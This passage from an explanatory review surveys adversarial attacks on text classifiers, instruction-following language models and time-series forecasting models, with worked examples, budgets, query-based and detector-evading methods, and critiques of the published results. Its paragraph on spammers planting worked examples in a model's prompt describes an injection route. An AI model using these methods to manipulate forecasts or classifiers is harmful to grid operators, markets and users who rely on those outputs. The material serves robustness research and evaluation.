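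These results are for attacks that add strings and may not hold for attacks that substitute synonyms. Howe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger models resisted word substitution somewhat better. In their own tests, model size helped more consistently when combined with adversarial training, though at any given model size the attacker could still keep up using less compute than the defender.

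### What a larger model costs the attacker

The computation needed for an attack changed more predictably. It always increased with model size, because every attack has to run the victim model many times and larger models need more computation per run. Attacks on larger Pythia models also took more rounds, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models took about the same number across sizes.

The computing needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters. Attacking a 14-billion-parameter model should therefore take about 28 times as much computing as attacking a 0.5-billion-parameter one, if both attacks need the same number of rounds. But the larger model's owner also needs about 28 times as much computing to classify each ordinary message.

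Attacks still take far less computing than building the model. On the spam task, GCG reached a 50% success rate against Pythia models using about a millionth of the computing used for their original training. The success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computing, with no obvious plateau.

A white-box attacker runs a copy of the model and pays the full cost of running it. In a black-box attack, the queries run on the owner's computers, and the attacker pays whatever the service charges per query, which may be nothing. A larger model therefore raises a black-box attacker's costs only if the owner raises the price or limits the number of queries.

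### The newest victim models

Howe and colleagues tested classifiers trained on thousands of labelled examples. In 2025, Sultana and colleagues instead attacked general-purpose models that worked from written instructions. Their success against GPT-4o shows that fluent rewrites can still fool a model much larger than BERT, but it doesn't show whether the model's size made it harder to fool.

An attacker can also target more parts of the input when a model works from instructions. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), which compares successive versions of the Llama and Qwen models, divides the input into a task description, the question, and any worked examples, and an attacker could alter any of these. With an ordinary spam filter, a spammer controls only the message, but if a company adds recent user reports to the model's input as worked examples, spammers could write some of those too.

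The victim models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o has since had several successors, so none of the figures measures the strongest models available in late 2026.

### What to check in a reported success rate

Success rates are comparable only if the attacks had the same limits. Even then, small differences can be noise, so a new attack that beats an old one by three points may not be better. Morris and colleagues, for example, report a success rate of 86.6% in one table and 91.1% in another for what appears to be the same TextFooler attack on BERT with film-review sentences.

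Human evaluations of text attacks vary widely in size and in what they measure. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that earlier evaluations used two people for TextFooler, three each for HotFlip and BERT-Attack, six for PWWS, 20 for the genetic attack and 297 for TextBugger. DeepWordBug's evaluation involved none. The results depend on whether people judged a text's label, its meaning or only its similarity to the original, and on whether they also saw unaltered texts. If they saw only altered texts, their ordinary disagreements look like damage done by the attack.

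Whether an outsider could carry out an attack depends on how many queries it needs, including any made in preparation. Vitorino and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could temporarily block long runs of nearly identical queries. This would seriously hinder an attack that needs 350 attempts per sentence but would barely affect one that needs two.

When interpreting an attack result, the name, size and date of the victim model matter more than the label "large language model". A 95% success rate against BERT may not hold for another model. Anyone who relies on a newer classifier should test the attack on that classifier, with the instructions and filters they use in practice, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model.

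## How is a forecasting model pushed to a wrong forecast?

Researchers attacked time-series classifiers before they attacked forecasting models. A time-series classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a label, so attacks designed for image classifiers work on it almost unchanged.

### Attacks on time-series classifiers

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) tested FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. They attacked a convolutional network trained on each of the 85 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled series. When each value could change by at most 0.1, on average FGSM lowered the network's accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%.

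One dataset contains spectrographs of coffee beans, which the network classifies as Arabica or the cheaper Robusta. FGSM cut its accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. A dishonest seller who could alter the readings might pass off Robusta as Arabica.

Short series were harder to attack. The shortest in the archive have only 24 values, and the attacks needed a limit of about 0.3 to work well on them. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that many small shifts add up, because a short series has fewer values to shift. On recordings of engine noise, BIM could bring accuracy close to zero as the limit grew, while FGSM's single long step became less effective.

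The altered series also transferred to a second convolutional network with a different design, which lost 38.2% of its accuracy on the FGSM series and 42.8% on the BIM series.

Some time-series classifiers have no gradient. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping (DTW) compares a new series with every labelled one, stretching or compressing them in time to find the best match, and assigns the new series the label of the closest match. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, attacked this classifier by training a small neural network to imitate its outputs. They then used this surrogate's gradient to train a second network to turn an ordinary series into an adversarial one. The second network can alter a new series without repeating the optimisation, so the attack could run on a small portable device.

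Karim and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded on all 42 datasets they tried, but the number of adversarial inputs varied widely. When they attacked a convolutional network using only its labels, they found 761 in one dataset and three in another. On a third dataset, they found none with most versions of the attack until they chose a different target label. They found the most with the white-box attack on the convolutional network, by a clear margin. Newer attacks also train a network to generate the altered series. *GENADA* (2026) still uses FGSM and its iterative version as baselines.

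### Forecast error as the loss

Attacks on forecasting models use the forecast error as the loss, usually the squared error averaged over the $H$ steps of the horizon:

$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}(\hat{y}_h - y_h)^2$$

where $\hat{y}_h$ is the forecast for step $h$ and $y_h$ is the true value. FGSM and PGD then work as before. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* describes early attacks of this kind on convolutional and recurrent networks, including some that forecast wind power.

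A model with two inputs shows what the attack does. Suppose it forecasts the next value as 0.6 times the latest value plus 0.3 times the one before. If the latest value is 50 and the one before is 40, the forecast is

$$0.6\times 50 + 0.3\times 40 = 42$$

An attacker who may change each value by at most 1 unit can raise them to 51 and 41, which raises the forecast from 42 to 42.9. No other permitted change moves it further. The shift is the 1-unit limit multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values, $1\times(0.6+0.3)=0.9$. If the second weight were −0.3, the attacker would raise the latest value and lower the one before, and the shift would still be 0.9.

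The attacker pushes the forecast up or down depending on the true value. If the true value is 40, the forecast of 42 is already too high, so the attacker follows the gradient and raises both inputs, which increases the squared error from 4 to 8.41. If the true value is 45, the attacker lowers both inputs, which takes the forecast to 41.1 and the squared error from 9 to 15.21.

In practice, an attacker doesn't know the true future value, but can use the model's forecast on the unaltered input instead. This gives no reason to choose between raising and lowering the forecast, since if the original forecast is 42, then 42.9 and 41.1 are equally far from it.

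Some published tests avoid the problem by calculating the loss from the true future values, an advantage that nobody attacking a live system could have. Another approach is to train a separate classifier to predict the better direction for each input. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* attributes this approach to Jiao and colleagues.

For a linear model with a single output, one FGSM step finds the best possible attack. For neural networks, attackers usually use PGD or BIM. They can also add momentum, which combines each new gradient with earlier ones. This keeps the steps from changing direction abruptly, and the perturbations tend to transfer better to other models.

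Changing every value in the look-back window is conspicuous. The budget in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, limits the share of time steps that the attacker may change as well as the size of each change. By default, the attack alters only the most recent values, because Zhang and colleagues found that changes near the forecast horizon did the most damage. In the two-input example, changing the latest value by 1 unit shifts the forecast by 0.6, twice as much as the same change to the earlier value.

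Other attacks choose the time steps separately for each input. One hides each value in turn to see how much it affects the forecast, much as TextFooler deletes words, and then alters only the most important values. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) uses a detector to limit how much the input changes. PGD runs until it reaches the detector's alarm threshold, so that detector doesn't flag the attack, though a different one might.

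### How to aim for a particular forecast

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a path for the forecast to follow and runs PGD to reduce the distance to it. Zhang and colleagues build this path from the clean forecast:

$$y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau)$$

Here $\hat{x}_\tau$ is the clean forecast for step $\tau$, $a$ stretches or flips it, and $c(\tau)$ adds an amount that can vary by step. The table applies the formula to an invented forecast of 2, 3, 3 and 4, measured as differences from the series' average.

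| Aim | Settings | Target path |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the forecast | $a=1.5$, $c(\tau)=0$ | 3, 4.5, 4.5, 6 |
| Flip it | $a=-1$, $c(\tau)=0$ | −2, −3, −3, −4 |
| Tilt it | $a=1$, $c(\tau)=0.5\tau$ | 2.5, 4, 4.5, 6 |
| Shift one step | $a=1$, $c(3)=2$, otherwise 0 | 2, 3, 5, 4 |

Flipping makes sense only for values that lie around zero. Applied to raw electricity demand, it would set a target of negative consumption.

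A targeted attack may not reach its target. In the two-input example, an attacker who wants a forecast of 45 can raise it only from 42 to 42.9, which closes 30% of the 3-unit gap. Zhang and colleagues report the results of targeted attacks as the percentage of the gap closed. FGSM can also overshoot a nearby target. If the attacker wants 42.3, a full FGSM step moves the forecast to 42.9, while PGD can approach 42.3 in smaller steps.

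Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, leaves out the target path and puts the slope of the forecast into the loss. If $m$ is the slope, the attacker minimises

$$c\,e^{-t\,d\,m}$$

where $t$ is 1 for an upward trend and −1 for a downward one, and $c$ and $d$ are positive constants. With $t$, $c$ and $d$ all equal to 1, a slope of −0.5 gives a loss of 1.65 and a slope of 0.5 gives 0.61, so lowering the loss tilts the forecast upwards. To flatten the forecast, the attacker minimises $c\,m^2$ instead.

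One version of the attack calculates the slope from the first and last points of the forecast. This barely changes the points in between, so a falling forecast may keep falling and then jump near the end. The other version uses the slope of the line of best fit, so it changes the overall trend. Luszczynski tested both on N-HiTS, a neural network he trained to forecast 20 days of share prices from the previous 100. He reports that the attacks could double the slope of its forecasts.

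The advantage of the slope loss is that it leaves the attack free to change the forecast's level and shape, which may make the desired trend easier to reach. One argument for it is that attackers can't realistically draw a new target path for every input, but the formula used by Zhang and colleagues produces a tilted path automatically from any forecast.

### Forecasts built from random samples

Some models forecast a range of possible futures. A probabilistic autoregressive model predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next value, draws a random value from that distribution, and feeds it back in as if it had been observed. It repeats this until it has a complete path. The user can draw many paths to estimate quantities such as the average demand in 18 hours' time.

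When a model feeds its samples back in as inputs, an altered input also affects later forecasts through earlier ones. Suppose the two-input model gives the mean of each new value. Raising the latest observed value by 1 raises the first forecast by 0.6 and the second by 0.66. Of that 0.66, 0.36 comes through the first forecast and 0.3 comes directly from the altered value.

The random draws make the gradient hard to calculate. If an attacker changes the input and draws new paths, their average may differ because of the change or because of chance. *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models* (Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues, 2020) compared two solutions.

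The score-function method treats the sampled paths as fixed and calculates how a change to the input would alter their probabilities. For $K$ paths, the estimate is

$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}[\chi(y)] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\chi(y^k)\,\nabla_\delta \log q(y^k \mid x+\delta)$$

where $\chi(y^k)$ is the quantity of interest on path $k$, such as demand at a certain hour, and $q$ is the probability density that the model gives to the path. A change that makes high-demand paths more likely will raise the average. The method makes no use of how $\chi$ changes along a path, and its estimates vary a lot from one set of samples to the next.

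The reparametrisation method draws the randomness first and then keeps it fixed. Each new value is

$$y_i = \mu_i + \eta_i\,\sigma_i$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the model's mean and standard deviation, and $\eta_i$ is a random number that doesn't depend on the input. In the two-input example, with a standard deviation of 2 and $\eta_1=0.5$, the first sampled value is $42+1=43$. If the attacker raises the latest observed value by 1 and keeps $\eta_1$ the same, the sample becomes 43.6. The whole difference of 0.6 comes from the attack. Once the random numbers are fixed, the path is an ordinary function of the input, so the attacker can calculate its gradient and average over many paths.

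Dang-Nhu and colleagues tested both methods on recurrent networks with two sets of data. The first consisted of daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2000, and the networks took 241 prices as input and forecast the next ten. They measured the total change to the input as $\varepsilon$, the square root of the sum of the squared price changes, with each change expressed as a fraction of the price. Limiting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 therefore allows a 10% change to one price or a 1% change to each of 100 prices. Under this limit, reparametrisation changed the model's recommendation to buy or sell in 16% more cases than the score-function method.

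In the second test, the model forecast the next day's hourly electricity consumption from a week of readings. The attack tried to change the forecast for the 18th hour by half. At the largest budget described, 1.0, reparametrisation made the model underestimate consumption by at least 20% in 70% of cases. The altered forecasts often stayed close to the originals for the first few hours and fell later, probably because the loss covered only the 18th hour. The attack took about three hours for 256 inputs, or roughly 42 seconds each.

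### Changing one series to spoil another

A multivariate model forecasts several series together, so an attacker may be able to change the forecast for one series by altering only the history of another. For example, if a model's forecast for one household includes 0.2 times the latest reading from another, raising that reading by 5 units raises the forecast by 1 unit.

*Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, by Liu, Park and colleagues, develops this into an indirect attack with a limit on how many series it may change. Checking every possible selection of series would take too long, so the attack uses a shortcut:

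1. Run PGD as if every series could change, with a limit on the size of each change.
2. Add up the absolute changes to each series, leaving out the target series.
3. Keep the changes to the series with the largest totals, up to the allowed number.
4. Return all the other series to their original values.

A second version learns a random rule for which series to change and by how much. The number of series changed stays within the limit only on average, so a single draw can exceed it.

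Liu and colleagues tested both versions on DeepVAR, a probabilistic model that forecast ten series at once. They targeted one series in the electricity data and two in the traffic data. The table gives the weighted quantile loss, which measures the error of forecasts that give a range of outcomes, with higher values meaning worse forecasts.

| Limit on series changed | Electricity: fixed choice | Electricity: random choice | Traffic: fixed choice | Traffic: random choice |
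|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.285 | 0.291 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| 1 | 0.341 | 0.436 | 0.219 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.577 | 0.914 | 0.277 | 0.272 |
| 7 | 0.669 | 0.999 | 0.362 | 0.353 |

On the electricity data, changing one of the nine other series raised the error by 20% with the fixed choice and 50% with the random choice. Changing five series doubled or tripled the error. The results were much weaker on the traffic data, where changing one or three series with the fixed choice made the forecasts slightly better, and the random choice had no consistent advantage.

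The improvements probably have two causes. The attack pulls the forecast towards a chosen target, which can also bring it closer to the true value. It also plans the changes to all the series together and then discards most of those changes, so the remaining ones may not work well on their own.

A perturbation raises the error more when it takes the links between series into account. Liu and colleagues altered one electricity series to mislead a model that reads only that series, then fed the altered series to DeepVAR, which forecasts several series together. DeepVAR's error for the target series rose from 0.288 to 0.322. It rose to 0.390 when they designed the change for DeepVAR itself.

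### Attacks that use frequencies

Any regularly sampled series is a sum of waves. Slow waves make up trends and daily or weekly cycles, while fast ones make up sudden jumps and jitter. The Fourier transform calculates the strength and timing of each wave. An attack can use this information to avoid adding obvious jitter to a smooth series.

*Fre-CW*, by Feng, Chen and colleagues, adapts an image attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W) that minimises the size of the perturbation and the distance to the target together. Fre-CW adds the same two aims in terms of frequencies. If $x'$ is the altered input, $f(x')$ its forecast, $y^*$ the target path and $\mathcal{F}$ the Fourier transform, the attacker minimises

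$$(1-\alpha)\big[\|x'-x\|_2 + \text{MSE}(f(x'),y^*)\big] + \alpha\big[|\mathcal{F}(x')-\mathcal{F}(x)| + |\mathcal{F}(f(x'))-\mathcal{F}(y^*)|\big]$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the frequency terms. These terms keep the input's frequency components close to the original's and bring the forecast's closer to the target's. After each step, the attack clips any change larger than 0.25 on the normalised series.

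Feng and colleagues attacked PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a simple linear model, on six datasets. The table shows some of the PatchTST results as average absolute errors. A lower error means a better attack in the targeted columns, because the forecast is closer to the target, while a higher error means a better attack in the untargeted columns. ETTh1 and ETTh2 contain hourly readings from electricity transformers.

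| Attack | ETTh1, targeted | Weather, targeted | Electricity, targeted | ETTh1, untargeted | ETTh2, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.420 | 0.216 | 0.247 | 0.405 | 0.336 |
| FGSM | 0.359 | 0.196 | 0.187 | 0.517 | 0.488 |
| PGD | 0.357 | 0.125 | 0.185 | 0.531 | 0.514 |
| C&W | 0.349 | 0.093 | 0.164 | 0.490 | 0.534 |
| Fre-CW | 0.340 | 0.086 | 0.154 | 0.498 | 0.552 |

Fre-CW came closest to the target on every dataset, but the frequency terms accounted for only a small part of the reduction in distance. On the weather data, C&W without these terms reduced the distance from 0.216 to 0.093, or by 57%, compared with 60% for Fre-CW. On ETTh1, Fre-CW reduced the distance by only 19%. Feng and colleagues also describe Fre-CW as better than FGSM and PGD at untargeted attacks, but both did more damage than Fre-CW on ETTh1.

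The targets in these tests were 10% above the true future values, which a real attacker wouldn't know. An attacker could aim 10% above the clean forecast instead, but the figures don't show how well that would work.

### Searching with queries alone

A forecasting service normally returns numbers, so a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences. They get one forecast with an input value raised slightly and another with it lowered by the same amount, then compare the two. In the two-input example, setting the latest value to 50.1 gives a forecast of 42.06, and setting it to 49.9 gives 41.94. Dividing the 0.12 difference in forecasts by the 0.2 difference in inputs gives the weight of 0.6. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) uses this method against forecasts of electricity load, then changes only the inputs with the largest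 estimated gradients.

Each gradient takes two queries per input value. For a week of hourly readings, one step takes 336 queries, and a 20-step attack would take 6,720.

Zhang and colleagues also use SimBA, a method that needs fewer queries per step. The attacker picks a direction at random and moves the input a small distance along it. If the forecast gets closer to the attacker's goal, they keep the change. If not, they try the opposite direction, and if that also fails, they restore the input and pick another direction. A direction can be a change to a single time step or a slow wave across the whole window. Testing a direction takes at most two new queries, however long the window is, but many directions may move the forecast only slightly closer to the goal, if at all.

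*TSFAdv*, an attack from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, builds on natural evolution strategies, which send several random variations of the input to the victim model and estimate the gradient from how much each one helps the attack. To guide this estimate, TSFAdv first analyzes how sensitive forecasting models are to changes in the strength and timing of waves of different frequencies. It is limited to 200 queries. With a look-back window of 96 values, finite differences would use 192 of those on a single gradient.

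Across seven model designs, TSFAdv reports a median increase of 38.78% in shape distortion, measured with dynamic time warping (DTW), and 26.47% in slope error. Average error can miss faults of this kind, such as a forecast that rises when it should fall. The increases appear to be relative to earlier attacks, so they don't measure how far the forecasts moved in megawatts or degrees.

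## How much damage can a realistic attacker do to a forecast?

Most attacks on forecasting models alter one look-back window at a time, as if no other forecast used the same data. But a system that runs continuously uses each measurement in many forecasts, and it makes each forecast before the outcome is known. Both facts limit an attacker who can only alter readings as they arrive.

### One reading appears in many windows

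Suppose a model reads the last 96 hourly values and makes a new forecast every hour. Each reading is used in 96 forecasts, moving back one place in the input window each time. An attack that optimises each window separately will usually choose many different changes for the same reading.

Su, Bao and Zhang point out in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* that an attacker cannot give the same reading a different value for each forecast once it is part of a fixed record. The attacker would have to alter the stored reading again before each forecast, which would be easy to detect.

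The change that most raises one forecast can lower the next. Suppose a model's forecast is the latest value minus half the one before, and an attacker can change each value by up to 1 unit. To raise a single forecast as far as possible, they raise the latest value by 1 and lower the one before by 1, which increases the forecast by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An hour later, the value they raised has become the one before, so it now needs to be lower to raise the new forecast.

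| Reading | Best change for the 10:00 forecast | Best change for the 11:00 forecast | Best shared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | −1 | Not used | +1 |
| 10:00 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 11:00 | Not yet recorded | +1 | +1 |
| Rise in the forecast | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 each |

With one shared change per reading, the attacker can't raise every forecast by more than 0.5. Each change raises one forecast by its full size and lowers the next by half that amount, so over a long series its net contribution is only half its size.

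An attacker who wants to shift every forecast in the same direction may have to accept a smaller shift in each, depending on the model and the attacker's aim. If the model instead adds 0.6 times the latest value and 0.3 times the one before, there is no conflict, because raising every reading raises every forecast. Even in the first model, an attacker who doesn't care about direction can alternately raise and lower the readings by 1, which shifts the forecasts by 1.5, alternately up and down. This doesn't keep the forecasts high, though, and the zigzag may be easy to see.

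An attacker who intercepts the data on its way to a forecasting service could also avoid the constraint by altering every request separately. The service would have to compare successive requests to notice that the noon reading keeps changing.

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, set the same requirement for attacks on a classifier at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The classifier reads sliding windows of beam-loss measurements to help operators align crystals that deflect stray particles. Each new window may contain one new altered reading, but earlier changes must stay. The attack still produced wrong labels that persisted across adjacent windows. The researchers were concerned with sensor noise and radiation, not sabotage, and a wrong label isn't directly comparable to a forecast error.

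### Adding up gradients for each reading

Su, Bao and Zhang keep one list of changes for the whole series, with one entry per timestamp. To decide how to alter a reading, they add up its gradients from all the windows that contain it:

$$g_t=\sum_{i\,:\,v_t\in x_i}\nabla_{v_t}L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $v_t$ is the reading at time $t$, $x_i$ is a window that contains it, $\delta_i$ is the part of the shared list that falls inside that window, and $y_i$ is the true future for that window. The attack repeats four steps:

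1. Run the model on every window with the current changes and calculate each window's gradient.
2. For each reading, add up the gradients from all the windows it appears in.
3. Combine this sum with the sums from earlier rounds, as other attacks with momentum do, and move the reading by 1% of its value in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any total change that exceeds 10% of the reading.

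In the small model, suppose the attacker tries to raise the forecast itself. Each reading then has a gradient of +1 in the window where it is the latest value and −0.5 in the next window. These sum to +0.5, so the attack raises every reading, which is the best shared solution. The method needs one gradient per window in each round, about the same as PGD.

However, the sum includes windows that don't exist yet when the reading arrives. If the model uses 96 hourly values to forecast the next 96, the last window containing the noon reading ends 95 hours later, and the actual values for its forecast period cover another 96 hours. The method therefore uses almost eight days of future data to choose one change. A real attacker could use predictions instead, but would probably do less damage.

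### What consistency costs the attacker

Su, Bao and Zhang tested their method on FreTS, SegRNN, TimesNet and iTransformer, four neural networks with different designs. Each network took 96 steps as input and forecast the next 96, and the attacker could change each reading by up to 10% of its own value. The table gives the average increase in mean squared error when every attack must use one shared change per reading. MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum. In the transfer columns, the attacker designs the changes on one of the four networks and uses them against the other three.

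| Attack | ETT, white-box | Electricity, white-box | Traffic, white-box | ETT, transfer | Electricity, transfer | Traffic, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6.1% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| BIM | 6.3% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| PGD | 4.6% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 6.4% | 8.4% | 3.1% | 4.3% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Summed gradients | 10.9% | 25.7% | 9.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 2.1% |

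Summing the gradients worked best on every dataset, but the damage was modest. On ETT, which contains readings from electricity transformers, the average absolute error rose by 6.7%, for example from 42 units to about 45. The average for electricity consumption is high in large part because iTransformer's squared error rose by 55.6%, while the other three networks' errors rose by 15% to 24%.

The gap between the methods is probably wider than it should be. Su, Bao and Zhang made each older attack consistent by randomly picking one of the changes it had calculated for each reading. In the small model, each reading would then change by +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the average rise in the forecast would be zero. An attacker limited to FGSM could do better by averaging the gradients first.

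PGD's low figures probably also reflect its settings. It starts from a random point within the budget, then takes ten steps of 1%. A reading that starts 10% below its original value can therefore at most return to that value, even if every step goes in the right direction. FGSM uses the whole 10% in one step.

Su, Bao and Zhang also tested the older attacks against TimesNet on the traffic data, letting them change the same reading differently in each window. Seven of the eight then raised the model's squared error by 60% to 105%. When the change to each reading had to be the same in every window, those seven raised the error by at most 3.8%, while summed gradients raised it by 15.5%. Evaluating TimesNet without this consistency requirement would therefore show roughly four to seven times as much damage as the best consistent attack caused.

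On average, the stronger, inconsistent changes altered the squared error of the other networks (FreTS, SegRNN and iTransformer) by less than 1%, and some made the forecasts slightly more accurate. Summed gradients transferred best, but raised the error by only 0.9%. An attacker without access to the victim model would have done almost no damage to the traffic forecasts, with or without the consistency rule.

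### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who works in real time also has to decide when to act, because altering every reading takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. *INTARG*, from April 2026, describes an attack on a convolutional network that forecasts a household's electricity use one step ahead. The attacker can see the network's parameters and a rolling buffer of recent data, and can alter incoming readings but not the training data or the anomaly detector.

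In INTARG, the attacker chooses when to attack using the network's prediction interval, the range that should contain the next value with a given probability. At each step, the attacker compares the width of the current interval with recent widths and, if it is among the widest 10%, alters the input using FGSM or one of two iterative versions of it. The threshold moves with the data, so the attacker acts on fewer than 10% of steps overall. Many of these steps fall at times of peak demand, when a bad forecast can cause more trouble.

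The test used minute-by-minute data from one household and from 25 homes in and around Austin, Texas. On the single-household data, *INTARG* reports that the error was up to 2.17 times as high under its attack as under one that ignores the intervals. On the data from the 25 homes, it was up to 2.42 times as high. Both figures count only the steps that the attacker altered, and neither compares the attack with ordinary forecasts.

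This comparison may overstate the attack's effect by including errors that would have happened anyway. A wide interval normally indicates high uncertainty, although *INTARG* describes it as a sign of high confidence. Forecasts tend to be worse when uncertainty is high, even without an attack, and the published comparison doesn't include the clean error for those moments.

Results with a larger budget suggest this is a real problem. On the household data, tripling the budget for BIM raised INTARG's error only from 0.280 to 0.310, while the comparison attack's error rose from 0.129 to 0.287. If most of INTARG's error came from the altered readings, tripling the size of the changes should have had a larger effect. At the largest budget, INTARG's error was only 8% higher than the comparison attack's.

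*INTARG* also reports that its attacks are harder to detect. With FGSM at the smallest budget on the household data, a detector's F1 score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. The F1 score combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a detector that catches most attacks can still score low if it raises many false alarms. For example, a detector that catches nine of ten attacks but also raises 90 false alarms scores 0.165. The detector in *INTARG* still caught many of the attacks but also flagged many clean inputs. Someone would have to investigate all those alarms, so the attack could still go unnoticed in practice.

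### Models trained on many series

A company can use a pretrained forecasting model instead of training its own. This may help an attacker, who can download the same model and practise on it. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* tested six such models on eight datasets, including traffic, electricity, weather, sales and US births. Each model took 128 past values as input.

Zhang and colleagues measured the increase in absolute error relative to the error on clean data. A value of 1 means the error doubled, and 15 means it rose by 15 times its clean value. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the eight datasets, using the revised version of December 2025. Each result is an average over several budgets. PGD is a white-box attack, and SimBA is a black-box attack.

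| Model | PGD | SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.59 to 48.79 | 0.96 to 3.99 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.37 to 1.60 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | −0.01 to 0.23 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| Chronos | Not tested | 0.05 to 1.11 |
| TabPFN-TS | Not tested | 0.52 to 2.50 |

TimesFM did far worse than the others under PGD. On the solar power data, its clean forecasts missed by 36% of the actual output on average, so an increase of 48.79 times would mean an average miss of about 18 times the output. A simple check against the plant's capacity would catch such a forecast, so this result is better evidence of how unstable TimesFM can be than of what a careful attacker would do. Forecasts with smaller errors could be more dangerous because people might believe them.

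Targeted attacks are a better test of how well an attacker can control a forecast. PGD moved TimesFM's forecast 58% to 80% of the way from its clean values to the target when the target scaled, flipped or tilted the whole path, but only 27% to 47% of the way when the target moved just one part of it.

Against UniTS, the attacks on one part of the forecast produced results further from the target than the clean forecast was. This probably reflects the attackers' search method more than any resistance in UniTS. An attacker can measure the distance to their own target, so they could keep the best input found so far, starting with the original, and never do worse than no attack.

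Zhang and colleagues also found that giving a model more history can make it more vulnerable. With half the readings open to attack, extending the look-back window from 128 to 512 values made the error under PGD more than seven times as large. The longer window gives the attacker four times as many readings to alter. In tests by Su, Bao and Zhang, however, SegRNN's error under attack fell as the window grew from 48 to 120 values. The two findings may not conflict, since the models, window lengths and attack budgets were different.

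Larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, although the 200-million-parameter version of TimesFM did worse than the 500-million-parameter version. Size had no consistent effect under SimBA.

### Were the changes small?

Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but this is hard to judge from the limit they set. They let the attacker change each reading by up to $\varepsilon$ times the variance of the input, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.25 and 1. Variance is measured in squared units, so if they applied the formula to the raw data, the size of the limit relative to the readings would depend on the choice of units.

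An electricity demand series might average 500 megawatts, range from 350 to 650, and have a standard deviation of 50. In megawatts, the variance is 2,500, so the attacker could change each reading by 625 to 2,500 megawatts, which is more than the average demand. In gigawatts, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the variance is 0.0025, so under the same formula the attacker could change each reading by only 0.6 to 2.5 megawatts.

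If the series is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, its variance is also 1 and the units no longer matter. The budget is then between a quarter of a standard deviation and a whole one, which is still considerable if the attacker changes every reading.

Other tests use different limits. For example, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, uses 2% of a dataset's mean. The table applies each limit to the same invented series.

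| Test | Limit on each change | Largest change at a reading of 500 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Jiang and colleagues | 2% of the dataset's mean | 10 megawatts |
| *INTARG* | 5% to 15% of the range in the first buffer | 15 to 45 megawatts |
| Su, Bao and Zhang | 10% of the reading | 50 megawatts |
| Zhang and colleagues, if the data are rescaled first | 25% to 100% of a standard deviation | 12.5 to 50 megawatts |

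An operator might not notice a 50-megawatt change in a series that already varies by that much, but the same change would be obvious in a steadier series. A limit based on the usual measurement error would be easier to interpret, because readers could see whether the changes could pass for noise. Fink and colleagues took this approach at CERN, basing their limits on the noise in each sensor and the fluctuations shared by both sensors.

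### Does TimeMoE resist attacks or hide its gradients?

SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets. On the weather data, SimBA raised the error by 41% and PGD by 4%. TimeMoE looks much sturdier than TimesFM when tested only with PGD, which raised its error by at most 81%.

A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker can learn, so a well-designed white-box attack should do at least as much damage within the same budget. SimBA found harmful changes that PGD missed. Researchers call this gradient masking, in which the model is still vulnerable but its gradient points the attacker in unhelpful directions.

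Zhang and colleagues suggest a likely cause. TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, a network that sends each part of its input to a few of many smaller networks. A slight change to the input can switch which smaller networks are used. PGD relies on the gradient, which describes only the current route, so it can't account for the effect of a switch. SimBA applies a change and checks the resulting forecast, which includes the effect of any switch.

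There is stronger evidence that UniTS is robust. PGD hurt it more than SimBA did on every dataset, so there is no similar sign of masking, and SimBA never raised its error by more than 23%. Without an attack, UniTS was about as accurate as TimesFM on several datasets, so accurate models don't seem to have to be fragile. Zhang and colleagues attribute its robustness to training on several kinds of task, but UniTS differs from the other models in many ways, and the test can't isolate the cause.

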